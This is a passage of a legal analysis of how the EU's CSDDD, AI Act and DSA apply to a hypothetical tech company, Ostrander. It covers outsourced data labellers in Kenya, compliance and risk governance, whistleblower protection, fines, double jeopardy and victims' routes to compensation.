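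The CSDDD cannot help the Kenyan claimants with what happened before 2029. For later cases, its advantage is that a company's duties do not depend on whether local law treats the company as the employer. Even if Kenya's new law protected client companies from lawsuits in Kenya, those covered by the directive would still have to deal with harm at their Kenyan contractors.

The AI Act regulates the data that labellers produce. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they label data, and Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data comes from and how they curated it. A developer could meet these rules with accurate labels from people who earn too little to live on. Working conditions would matter only indirectly, for example if exhausted labellers made so many mistakes that the data became unreliable.

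The DSA requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and what qualifications, training and support they have. It sets no minimum for pay, hours or counselling. Sama's moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from across Africa, so a platform's figures for German or Polish may leave out such workers.

### Ostrander's contractor in Nairobi

Suppose Ostrander's Kenyan contractor employs 1,200 people to label images and review search results that users have reported. It pays them EUR 240 a month on one-month contracts, and some spend whole days looking at violent material. Suppose also that a living wage in Nairobi is EUR 400 a month.

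**Scoping.** ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) explains that the "general areas" Ostrander must identify first can be segments of the supply chain or categories of purchases, as well as places. Press reports and the Kenyan lawsuits should be enough to identify outsourced labelling and moderation in Kenya as one such area. Ostrander does not yet have to investigate each contractor.

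For its in-depth assessment, Ostrander must first seek information from sources other than the contractor, because the limit on information requests applies to contractors with fewer than 5,000 employees. Ostrander's own software already records how long each person works and how much violent material they see. Ostrander can also consult the workers and their union. But it probably needs the contractor to supply payroll records and explain why particular people were dismissed.

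ClientEarth expects that companies will still be able to request information from smaller partners in many in-depth assessments. That seems right for payroll records, which few outsiders can see. The greater danger is that a company will use the limit on such requests as an excuse not to ask. The excuse would be weak, because the duty to act also covers harm that the company "should have" identified.

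The limit does not apply to a contractor with 6,000 employees, although Ostrander would still have to show that its questions were necessary. For a multinational outsourcing group, whether the limit applies may depend on whether the "business partner" is the whole group or its small Kenyan subsidiary, and the directive does not specify whose employees to count.

Subcontracting could also delay the assessment. If Ostrander buys the work through an Irish firm, the contractor in Nairobi is only an indirect partner. Where harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas, Ostrander may first assess those involving direct partners. ClientEarth considers equal likelihood or severity difficult to demonstrate and adds that the company must return to the other areas afterwards.

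**Prevention and corrective plan.** Low pay is already happening and new cases of trauma are likely, so Ostrander needs both a corrective plan and a prevention plan. One document could serve as both and require:

- pay of at least EUR 400 a month, which an independent verifier checks against payroll records
- no more than two hours of violent material a day, a limit that Ostrander's software can enforce
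- confidential counselling, which continues for a year after a worker leaves
- one-year employment contracts, backed by a promise from Ostrander to buy a year's work
- reinstatement of anyone dismissed for union activity.

The pay rise would cost EUR 160 × 1,200 × 12, or about EUR 2.3 million a year. That is roughly 0.001 per cent of Ostrander's worldwide turnover, so Ostrander could hardly call the measure unavailable. If the contractor's turnover is EUR 12 million, however, the same sum is almost a fifth of it.

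The contractor may count as a small or medium-sized business despite its 1,200 employees. Under the EU accounting rules that the CSDDD uses, a company with more than 250 employees still qualifies if it stays within the limits for turnover (EUR 50 million) and assets (EUR 25 million). If this contractor stays within both limits and does not belong to a large group, Ostrander must pay for the verifier and may have to finance part of the pay rise.

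Suppose the contractor accepts the money but keeps dismissing union members. If the plan fails, Ostrander must, as with the server factory, suspend the work if it legally can, unless the loss of 1,200 incomes would be manifestly worse than the abuse. If it suspends the work, it must give reasonable notice and reduce the resulting harm, for instance by paying wages for a transition period.

These safeguards apply when a company suspends a partner because of harm. They would not apply if Ostrander left for an ordinary commercial reason, such as a cheaper automated system, even though the workers would be no better off. The campaign for better conditions could then end when the contract did. Some at Sama believed this had happened when the Swedish reports appeared.

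**Remedy.** If Ostrander's price was too low for the contractor to pay a living wage, the two companies probably caused the low pay jointly, and Ostrander would owe the workers a share of the shortfall. Ostrander's responsibility for the workers' trauma is even clearer if it chose the material and set the daily quota. Paying for psychiatric treatment would then be an obvious remedy. If the contractor dismissed union members against Ostrander's wishes, Ostrander would not owe them a remedy.

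Ending the contract would not end the duty to repair. Former workers could also still use Ostrander's complaints procedure.

### Workers hired through a task platform

Suppose Ostrander buys the same work through a platform with 300 office employees and 200,000 self-employed workers. The platform is still an upstream partner. The Annex expressly gives self-employed workers a right to an "adequate living income", so Ostrander cannot ignore their pay, even though they have no employment contracts.

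The directive's limit on information requests works badly for platform work. It counts employees, so the platform seems to fall below the 5,000 threshold even though 200,000 people work through it. Ostrander must therefore try other sources before asking the platform about pay, but the workers are scattered, may use pseudonyms and often have no union. The directive also names business partners' employees as stakeholders, so self-employed workers must rely on its broader wording about individuals whose rights a company directly affects.

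Ostrander does know the price of each task. If it pays two cents per image and a worker labels 100 images in an hour, the worker earns at most EUR 2. If the worker spends another half hour looking for tasks, the rate falls to about EUR 1.33 an hour, before any platform fee. Ostrander could increase these earnings by raising the price or paying for waiting time, but a code of conduct would not change them.

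### Two related labour laws

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. It also restricts how platforms may use software to monitor and manage people. It covers online tasks and platforms based outside the EU, but only when the work is done in the EU. It could therefore benefit a labeller in Lisbon but not one doing the same task in Nairobi.

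The Forced Labour Regulation will ban products made with forced labour from the EU market from 14 December 2027. It applies to products, so a purely digital service such as a search engine or online access to a model appears to be outside its scope. Downloadable software is less clearly excluded, because the Court of Justice has treated it as goods under another EU law when the buyer received a permanent licence. Smart glasses are clearly a product, and labelling the data for their software could arguably be part of making them. Low pay alone would not trigger the ban, because forced labour means work that someone does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty.

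## Who inside the company must answer for the risks?

The DSA requires a company to appoint a compliance officer for its systemic risks and gives the company's management specific duties. The AI Act lets a model developer organise itself as it likes, although the Code of Practice describes who should do what. The CSDDD does not require a compliance officer and places no duty on directors.

### The compliance function under the DSA

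Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires every very large platform or search engine to have a compliance function, a team of one or more officers who check whether the company obeys the DSA. The team must be independent of the company's operations, so the managers who run Ostrander's search engine cannot also run the team. It must also have enough authority and resources, and access to the management body (the people who direct the company, such as its board).

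The management body must make sure that the officers have the necessary qualifications, knowledge, experience and ability. The article does not prescribe a degree or an exam. Ostrander would probably need engineers as well as lawyers, because someone has to understand how the ranking algorithm works. The officers must:

- ensure that the company identifies and reports all the risks in Article 34 and takes adequate measures against them
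- organise and supervise the company's part in the yearly independent audit
- advise managers and employees on the DSA
- monitor compliance with the DSA and with any codes of conduct or crisis protocols the company has joined
- cooperate with the Commission and the national coordinator.

The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. Ostrander must give the regulators this person's name and contact details, and cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

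That rule prevents a product manager from removing the head, but it does not protect the head from the management body itself. Under a very similar rule in EU banking law, a bank can remove its head of risk only with the approval of the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the people who oversee the executives. Article 41 omits those words, so in some companies the executives whom the head has criticised could arguably approve the dismissal. The article also gives the head no power to stop a launch.

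The management body is accountable for keeping the compliance function independent and preventing conflicts of interest. At least once a year, it must approve and review the company's policies on systemic risk. It must also spend enough time on these risks, take an active part in decisions and provide adequate resources. A board that took the duty to provide resources seriously would ask for a realistic comparison of the number of moderators with their workload, which AliExpress lacked.

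These duties fall on the management body of the company that legally provides the service. If an Irish subsidiary provided Ostrander's search engine, the subsidiary's directors would have to approve the risk policies, even if engineers at the group's headquarters made the important decisions about the product.

### What the Code of Practice expects

Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention boards or officers. Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a developer can manage systemic risk, and Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) develops this into four responsibilities:

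| Responsibility | Task | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive who is not in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
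| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research owns the risk because they can change the model. But they also want to release it, so the code assigns monitoring to someone else.

A signatory that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but it may choose another structure. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warned that the code's structures "may conflict with existing processes and responsibility concepts". The conflict would be greatest at a company where one person leads both research and safety.

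The code makes this easier for smaller companies. The frontier laboratory with 300 employees would probably count as a small mid-cap company, so one board member could oversee its risk management. It would still need an executive to support and monitor the work, but the code does not repeat the requirement that this person stay out of research and product development. This is a weakness because a small laboratory's model can be as dangerous as Ostrander's. The AI Office could still object, because the presumption applies only if the arrangement suits the risks.

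The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests compete with training for the same chips. If Ostrander's head of research controlled all the chips, the testers might not get any until just before the launch.

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples of indicators include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, employees who feel able to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. Paying testers a bonus whenever a model launches on time would be a bad sign. Because the code's indicators are only examples, a company could miss one and still comply.

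### Quality management for high-risk systems

Article 17 of the AI Act is more prescriptive, but it applies to providers of high-risk AI systems and not to models as such. Ostrander will have to comply with it for its hiring tool from December 2027, but not for the model behind the tool.

*Article 17* of the AI Act lists 13 parts of a quality management system, including testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The last is "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each of the other parts. The system must be proportionate to the company's size. A provider that already has a quality system under other EU product rules, such as a medical device maker, may add these parts to it.

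VDE, a German engineering association, says that prEN 18286, a draft European standard for the AI Act, gives responsibility to top management and calls for defined roles throughout the organisation. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will benefit from a presumption of conformity, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

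The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, extends Article 17's requirements to "certain general-purpose AI systems", which the article does not mention. This is correct for a general-purpose system that is itself high-risk, but Article 17 gives no basis for applying the requirements to other general-purpose systems.

### How little the CSDDD prescribes

Article 7 of the CSDDD requires a company to build due diligence into its policies and risk management after consulting its employees, but lets the company decide who does the work. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made directors responsible for setting up and overseeing due diligence. Parliament and the Council dropped that rule before adopting the directive.

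Member states could reintroduce something similar, because Article 4 lets them set stricter rules than Article 7. Germany's 2021 supply chain law, for example, required companies to decide who would monitor their risk management and suggested appointing a human rights officer.

The closest thing to a named role in the directive is the authorised representative, which companies from outside the EU must appoint. Ostrander will have to choose a person or firm in the EU to receive letters from supervisors, and give it the powers and resources to cooperate with them. The representative does not have to assess any risks.

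### Protection for staff who report problems

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 prohibits employers from retaliating against people who report certain breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive also covers contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be late in adapting their laws.

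Suppose a tester in Dublin discovers that Ostrander deleted bad results before it sent its model report to the AI Office. The tester can report this through the Office's whistleblower tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

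The directive protects reports about breaches, so the tester's position is weaker if Ostrander has followed every rule and the tester simply thinks the release is reckless. The code is voluntary, but it goes further. One of its indicators is that a signatory does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. An engineer at Ostrander's headquarters outside the EU may have to rely mainly on local law.

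Article 30 of the CSDDD applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the national laws that transpose the CSDDD. A worker at the Kenyan contractor could also send Ostrander an anonymous tip, and Ostrander would have to take reasonable measures to prevent retaliation.

The DSA has no comparable article. The Commission opened a DSA whistleblower channel on 30 April 2024, according to AI CERTs, a certification company, but a channel does not itself give whistleblowers legal protection. An Ostrander employee who reports a weak assessment of the search engine may have protection only if the facts also involve another area that the directive covers, such as consumer or data protection, or if national law offers broader protection.

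### An organisation chart for Ostrander

Suppose a single Ostrander company provides both the model and the search engine, and has one board. This structure would satisfy the DSA, the Code of Practice and the CSDDD:

```
Board of directors
├── Risk committee
│   └── Internal audit
├── Head of DSA compliance
└── Chief executive
    ├── Chief risk officer
    │   ├── Model testing team
    │   └── Human rights and environment unit
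    ├── Head of research
    ├── Head of search
    └── Head of purchasing
```

| Person or unit | Job | Rule it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the policies on the search engine's risks every year | DSA, Article 41 |
| Risk committee | Oversees risk management for the model and prepares the board's decisions | Code, oversight |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the processes work | Code, assurance |
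| Head of DSA compliance | Monitors the search engine's compliance and warns the board | DSA, Article 41 |
| Chief risk officer and testing team | Test the model and check the head of research's decisions | Code, support and monitoring |
| Human rights and environment unit | Consults employees, drafts the due diligence policy and assesses suppliers | CSDDD, Articles 7 to 14 |
| Heads of research, search and purchasing | Reduce the risks in their own departments | Code, ownership, for the model; the company's choice for the rest |

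The risk committee, internal audit and a single records department can each serve all three laws. The code requires Ostrander to keep documents about a model for at least 10 years after launch, while the CSDDD requires five years from the date of each document. It would be simplest to keep everything for the longer period. One desk could also receive complaints and whistleblower reports, as long as only a few people can see who sent them.

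The head of DSA compliance and the chief risk officer should be different people. Article 41 requires "distinct responsibility" for the compliance function, and a chief risk officer who helped to write the search engine's risk assessment would be checking their own work if they also ran compliance. The DSA similarly bars an outside consultancy that advises Ostrander on that assessment from auditing it within the next 12 months.

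Ostrander is also limited in how far it can merge the teams because they need different expertise. Someone who knows how to get dangerous code out of a model may not know how to interview Kenyan workers without putting their jobs at risk. The human rights and environment unit also needs to work closely with the purchasing department, because it has to influence prices and deadlines. The unit can do the work for Ostrander's large Irish subsidiary too, but the subsidiary must adopt the policy itself and remains answerable to its own supervisor.

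The chart does not show who decides when executives disagree. Suppose the head of search wants to launch a feature that fills in online forms for users. The head of DSA compliance says the extra risk assessment is unfinished, and the chief risk officer thinks the filters are too weak. Neither objector has a legal veto, and the chief executive could overrule the chief risk officer. Ostrander would be wise to require board approval for any launch over such objections.

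### Do these functions change decisions?

There is little direct evidence that they do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the developers' published safety frameworks with the code. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient, but leadership could reject its advice, and a board committee could reverse leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, and the decision then went to the board and a separate trust.

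The other frameworks were less clear. xAI named no oversight body in its framework, although it has signed the code's safety chapter. Meta, which has not signed, referred to a "leadership team" without saying who belonged to it. The comparison shows what companies had written in their frameworks, some of which have since been revised. For Google DeepMind, it relied partly on an older version.

The same comparison describes one decision that an advisory group apparently influenced. OpenAI's group concluded that a version of GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" danger threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before releasing it. But the account comes from OpenAI and does not show that the leadership had wanted to release the model with weaker safeguards.

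The DSA offers even weaker evidence. An auditor can confirm that a compliance head reports to the board without learning whether the board has ever changed its mind after a warning. The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress over poor risk assessments even though the DSA required both to have a compliance function. Their compliance officers may have missed the problems, or may have warned management and been overruled.

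Research on banks is more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength and independence of the risk-management function at large American banking groups. Groups with stronger functions before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the function may not explain the whole difference.

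Griffin and Fornasari draw a more pessimistic lesson from the same crisis. They recall that the accounting scholar Michael Power criticised the "risk management of everything" before the crisis and wrote of the "risk management of nothing" after the banks' methods had failed.

The banking evidence also applies imperfectly to these three laws. A bank's risk officer can tell the board that a bad loan will cost the bank money, but Ostrander's officers will often have to argue for delaying a profitable product because it may harm people outside the company. A board has less reason to listen unless it expects a fine or a lawsuit.

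## Who enforces the duties, and can injured people sue?

National authorities will enforce the CSDDD, while the European Commission enforces the DSA's systemic-risk duties and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. All of them can fine companies, but the fines do not go to the people harmed. Those people usually have to sue for compensation, and their chances depend heavily on national law, because Omnibus I deleted the CSDDD's EU-wide ground of liability.

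### Powers and maximum fines

Ostrander's worldwide turnover of EUR 200 billion determines the most it could have to pay:

| | CSDDD | AI Act, general-purpose models | DSA, very large services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | National supervisory authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |
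| Maximum for Ostrander | EUR 6 billion | EUR 6 billion | EUR 12 billion |
| Other powers | Order the company to end a breach and repair the harm; take interim measures | Demand documents, evaluate the model, order its restriction, withdrawal or recall | Inspect premises, take interim measures, make a company's commitments binding |
| Fines by early December 2026 | None possible before July 2029 | None | EUR 870 million, on three companies |

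The fixed amount in Article 101 of the AI Act raises the maximum fine for small developers. If the frontier laboratory with 300 employees had a worldwide turnover of EUR 300 million, 3% would be EUR 9 million, so the maximum would be EUR 15 million. The Commission can fine a developer for a deliberate or negligent breach, for withholding documents, or for refusing access to the model. It must take account of commitments the developer has made under the Code of Practice.

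Before Omnibus I, member states had to set the CSDDD's maximum fine at 5% of turnover or more. The new figure is 3%, and states probably cannot exceed it. Article 27 requires them to set the maximum at 3%, and the preamble to Omnibus I calls for a "uniform maximum limit". Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* also treats 3% as a ceiling. ClientEarth maintains that states may still go higher, because the directive does not fully harmonise penalties.

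Within that limit, a national authority must consider how severe the harm was, what the company gained from the breach and how much it invested in helping its suppliers, according to the EU's consolidated text of the CSDDD. The authority must give the company time to put things right if possible, but may still fine it. If the company does not pay on time, the authority must be able to name it publicly.

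Under Article 26, anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can send a "substantiated concern" to any supervisory authority in the EU, which must forward it to the competent one. That authority must assess the concern and explain the result. A person with a legitimate interest can ask a court or another independent public body to review a failure to act. Under the DSA, users of online services can complain to their national coordinator, but they cannot force the Commission to open a case.

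### The fines so far

The Commission has fined three companies under the DSA: X (EUR 120 million), Temu (EUR 200 million) and AliExpress (EUR 550 million). *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) calls the last of these the largest to date. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach, so the Commission has accused companies far more often than it has fined them. In response to critics who call it hesitant, the Commission says that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

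The fines are also well below the maximum. Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, had revenue of roughly EUR 50 billion in 2024. If the 6% limit applies to the whole group's turnover, the Commission could have fined Temu up to about EUR 3 billion.

Enforcement can continue after a fine. After fining Temu €200 million, the Commission accepted the company's action plan on 26 October 2026. The plan contains five measures, including a risk analysis specific to Temu's platform, and Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports.

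The Commission can also close a case without a fine. On 30 November, 31 months after opening proceedings against Meta, it made the company's commitments binding. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). The investigation continues on other issues, including deceptive adverts.

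### Can regulators punish the same failure more than once?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. This protects companies too, and it covers heavy administrative fines. The Court of Justice explained how far this protection goes in two judgments of 22 March 2022, *bpost* and *Nordzucker*.

Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority had each fined the postal company bpost over the same system of discounts, the first EUR 2.3 million and the second about EUR 37.4 million. After a court annulled the smaller fine, bpost argued that the larger one punished it a second time. The Court of Justice held that what counts is whether the facts are the same, whatever name each law gives the offence. But two authorities may still pursue the same facts if:

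- the two laws pursue different, complementary objectives
- clear rules let the company foresee both cases and how the authorities will coordinate them
- the authorities do coordinate, and act close together in time
- the penalties together match the seriousness of the offence.

In *Nordzucker*, the German competition authority fined a sugar producer for a cartel while an earlier Austrian case against the same company was pending. Both cases drew on a telephone call about the Austrian market. The Court held that Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not covered the cartel's effects in Austria. Both authorities enforced the same EU ban on cartels, so nothing could justify punishing the same facts twice.

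Suppose Ostrander's search engine gives answers that encourage teenagers to starve themselves, because nobody tested it on questions about dieting. The Commission could fine Ostrander under the DSA and, if the failure also breached Article 55 of the AI Act, under that Act too. A national authority might add a CSDDD fine if it treated the design of the answers as part of Ostrander's own operations. The three maximum fines add up to EUR 24 billion, or 12% of turnover, but that total would hardly be proportionate to a single failure.

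Coordination between the DSA and the AI Act is easy because the Commission enforces both. The CSDDD sets up a network for national supervisors to coordinate with each other, but it has no procedure for coordinating their fines with the Commission's. A supervisor could treat an earlier DSA fine as a mitigating factor, since the list in Article 27 of the CSDDD is open. But without clear rules on coordination, Ostrander could challenge the later fine under *bpost*. Member states would be wise to include such rules when they transpose the directive.

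Ostrander could also cite *Nordzucker* to argue that all three laws pursue the same objective, as it might under the CSDDD's precedence clause. The argument is weaker here because the two competition authorities in *Nordzucker* enforced an identical ban, whereas the three laws share only a broad aim of protecting fundamental rights.

The Commission can fine a platform more than once for different failures. It fined Temu in May for its risk assessment, and in November it preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate. For example, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu closes individual shops but lets the trader behind them keep selling through others. TechCentral.ie's *EU warns Temu of hefty fine as banned products keep appearing* reports that Temu could be fined again, by up to 6% of turnover.

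The Commission can probably impose a second fine, because writing a poor assessment and failing to check products are different conduct. But if a court found that the facts were the same, a second fine from the same authority under the same law would be very hard to defend. The Commission avoided this problem with AliExpress by addressing both failures in one decision.

### Civil liability under the CSDDD before and after Omnibus I

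As adopted in 2024, Article 29 would have given victims the same basic claim in every member state. A victim had to prove that the company had intentionally or negligently breached its duty to prevent or end harm, and that this breach had damaged an interest protected by national law, such as health or property. Brunk (2026), in *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, a legal opinion written for the charity Oxfam, explains what remains of that article:

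| Issue | 2024 text | Since Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of liability | The same in every member state | National law decides |
| Damage caused only by a supplier | Company not liable | National law decides |
| Suits by unions and NGOs on a victim's behalf | States had to allow them | States may allow them |
| Injury outside the EU | The national law transposing the directive overrode foreign law | Foreign law usually applies, unless a state gives its own rules priority |
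| Compensation | Full, without punitive damages | The same, if national law makes the company liable |
| Time to sue | At least five years | The same |
| Injunctions, disclosure of evidence and affordable costs | Guaranteed | The same |

The five-year period begins only when the breach has ended and the victim knows, or should know, about the breach, the harm and who was responsible. If the victim makes a plausible case from the evidence reasonably available, the court can order the company to hand over more evidence.

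Under Article 29(5) of the consolidated directive, victims can also still claim the whole sum from a company that caused the damage jointly with its supplier. EAPIL's *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal* reports that this express rule would disappear, but it was written before the final adoption of Omnibus I.

Not all the changes favour companies. The 2024 text protected a company when a supplier alone had caused the damage, but national law may not. Commission staff conceded, in a paper Brunk quotes, that liability could increase in states with stricter rules.

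### Do member states still have to let victims sue?

Most of the German legal commentators whom Brunk surveys think member states no longer have to provide a claim for breaches of due diligence, and Clifford Chance agrees. On this reading, the remaining rules in Article 29 apply only if a state chooses to grant such a claim.

Brunk and ClientEarth take the opposite view. They rely on the preamble to Omnibus I, which calls for effective access to justice, and on the many provisions of the directive that still mention civil liability. Article 1, for instance, lists liability among the directive's subjects. Brunk adds that rules on compensation and time limits make little sense if no state has to provide a claim.

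The majority view fits the text better. Article 29(2) begins "Where a company is held liable pursuant to national law", so it applies only if national law makes the company liable. The EU deleted the paragraph that obliged states to create liability, and a preamble cannot restore that obligation.

However, the Court of Justice has sometimes allowed private claims that an EU law does not mention. Brunk finds that, in its case law, the Court considers whether the law protects individuals, whether public enforcement is too weak on its own, and whether a private claim fits the law's structure. He thinks these considerations generally support private claims under the CSDDD, but he calls the outcome unpredictable.

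Victims might also sue under Article 12, which requires a company to repair harm it has caused alone or jointly. This would be attractive because they would not have to prove fault. Brunk thinks it more likely, however, that only the supervisory authority can enforce Article 12, since the directive expressly empowers that authority to order repair.

Commentators also disagree about whether the EU must look at liability again. Clifford Chance reports that the EU removed the review of the liability rules, while EAPIL expected the Commission to reassess the need for a common regime. The final text requires the Commission to examine, by July 2031, how well national enforcement works and how it protects victims. That review could cover liability but does not have to.

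### Claims under the DSA and the AI Act

Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation, under EU and national law, for damage caused by a provider's breach of the regulation. It is doubtful whether users can rely on it for breaches of the systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. Griffin and Fornasari report the view that these articles are not clear and unconditional enough to give individuals rights they can enforce in court.

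Article 54 itself makes no exception for those duties. A Commission decision would make a claim easier, because Article 82 of the DSA bars national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter. Suppose a child chokes on a toy that AliExpress left on sale for weeks after identifying it as unsafe. If the July 2026 decision stands, the parents would not have to prove again that AliExpress breached Article 35, but they would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury. This would be harder for parents suing Temu over its risk assessment, who would have to show that a better assessment would have led Temu to remove that particular toy.

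Griffin and Fornasari also suggest an indirect route. If a platform refuses to give a researcher data, the researcher could ask a court to rule that a particular harm is a systemic risk. But the platform would still decide how to measure and reduce that risk.

The AI Act has no damages rule of its own. A victim can argue under national law that a developer who breached Article 55 was negligent, but a court might reply that a duty about risks "at Union level" protects the public rather than individuals. The EU's Representative Actions Directive covers both the AI Act and the DSA, so consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a breach that harms consumers collectively. They can also seek compensation if EU or national law provides a ground for it.

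The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

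### Product liability for software

People physically injured by software have a better route to compensation under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, including AI systems used online. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that this is likely.

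The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool cannot sue under it.

Member states had to transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A product from 2025 can come under the new rules later if the developer substantially modifies it, for example with a major update.

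If a state has missed the deadline, a victim there cannot rely on the new directive against a private company. Courts in that state must apply the existing law, which is based on a 1985 directive, and interpret it in line with the new directive as far as they can. The victim might also be able to sue the state for its delay.

It is also harder to sue over bad advice, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in *Krone* that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's answer resembles that tip, but a claimant can argue that the software itself was defective, for example because it had no working safeguard for children.

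### An injured labeller and an injured user

Suppose that in 2030 Achieng, who labels violent images for Ostrander's contractor in Nairobi, develops post-traumatic stress disorder. In the same year Marta, a 16-year-old in Milan, needs hospital treatment for heart damage after Ostrander's search engine encouraged her for weeks to eat less.

| Route | Achieng | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | A CSDDD authority can order Ostrander to repair the harm | The Commission can fine Ostrander under the DSA but cannot award her damages |
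| Damages for poor due diligence | Possible, but probably under Kenyan law | Only if national law grants a claim and the court treats the design as Ostrander's own operations |
| DSA, Article 54 | No, because she was not using the service | Possible, but uncertain for Articles 34 and 35 |
| AI Act | No damages rule | No damages rule, though a breach may help to prove negligence |
| Product liability | No, because the images harmed her and not a defect in the software | Probably her best route |

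Achieng's simplest option is to send a substantiated concern to a supervisory authority, which she can do without suing anyone. The authority can require Ostrander to hand over its records of how much violent material she saw. But it cannot send inspectors to Nairobi on its own authority, and it might not order Ostrander to pay her.

If Ostrander's Irish subsidiary buys the labelling, she can sue the subsidiary in Ireland. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, an Irish court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which is Kenya. Kenya's time limit for suing, normally three years for such claims, would then apply too, so she could lose the five years allowed under Article 29. She would avoid this problem if Ireland gave its own rules priority over foreign law.

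Kenya is a common-law country, so English judgments could influence the result. Brunk describes *Vedanta*, a 2019 case in which the UK Supreme Court set out when a parent company may be responsible for a subsidiary's conduct. The parent may be liable, for example, if it has taken over the management of the harmful activity or actively enforces its own safety policy. Achieng could argue that Ostrander managed her work through its software, which chose the images and set her quota.

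However, she works for a contractor, not a subsidiary. Brunk goes too far in inferring from a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling against Dyson that the same criteria extend to suppliers. The ruling decided where the case should be heard, and the passage he quotes only records what "is said" about suppliers. Kenya's new outsourcing law could also limit claims against client companies.

German law would set a different test if it applied. Brunk explains that a company can owe a duty of care if it uses its position as a supplier's main customer to dictate prices, quantities or deadlines, but not merely because it holds that position.

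Achieng might also find it hard to pay for a lawsuit. If she cannot work for two years, she loses EUR 5,760 in wages, at EUR 240 a month, plus the cost of treatment. Few European lawyers would take on Ostrander for that sum, but a union could combine her claim with those of several hundred colleagues. She would benefit from a state that still allows such suits, as Germany can by keeping the provision in its 2021 supply chain law that lets unions and NGOs sue for victims.

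If Marta relies on product liability, she does not have to prove that anyone at Ostrander was careless. Ostrander would probably answer that dieting advice is information, as in *Krone*. Marta could reply that the software should have detected a child in danger and stopped encouraging her. The court could order Ostrander to disclose its tests. If they had already revealed the problem, Ostrander could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it. If the small frontier laboratory had supplied the model, Marta could also sue the laboratory as the maker of a defective component.

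### Are private lawsuits a good way to enforce risk duties?

Brunk supports private suits as a complement to public enforcement, because supervisory authorities have limited money and staff and can hardly investigate suppliers abroad, while a victim may already know what happened at the factory. In *Muñoz*, a case on quality standards, the Court of Justice also found that private actions complement the authorities' checks and help to prevent practices that are often hard to detect.

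Another reason to let victims sue is that courts are more politically independent than supervisors. Griffin and Fornasari expect enforcement of the CSDDD to vary with each government's economic and industrial policy. A government that wants to attract Ostrander's next data centre can give its supervisor a small budget, but its courts must still decide the cases that victims bring.

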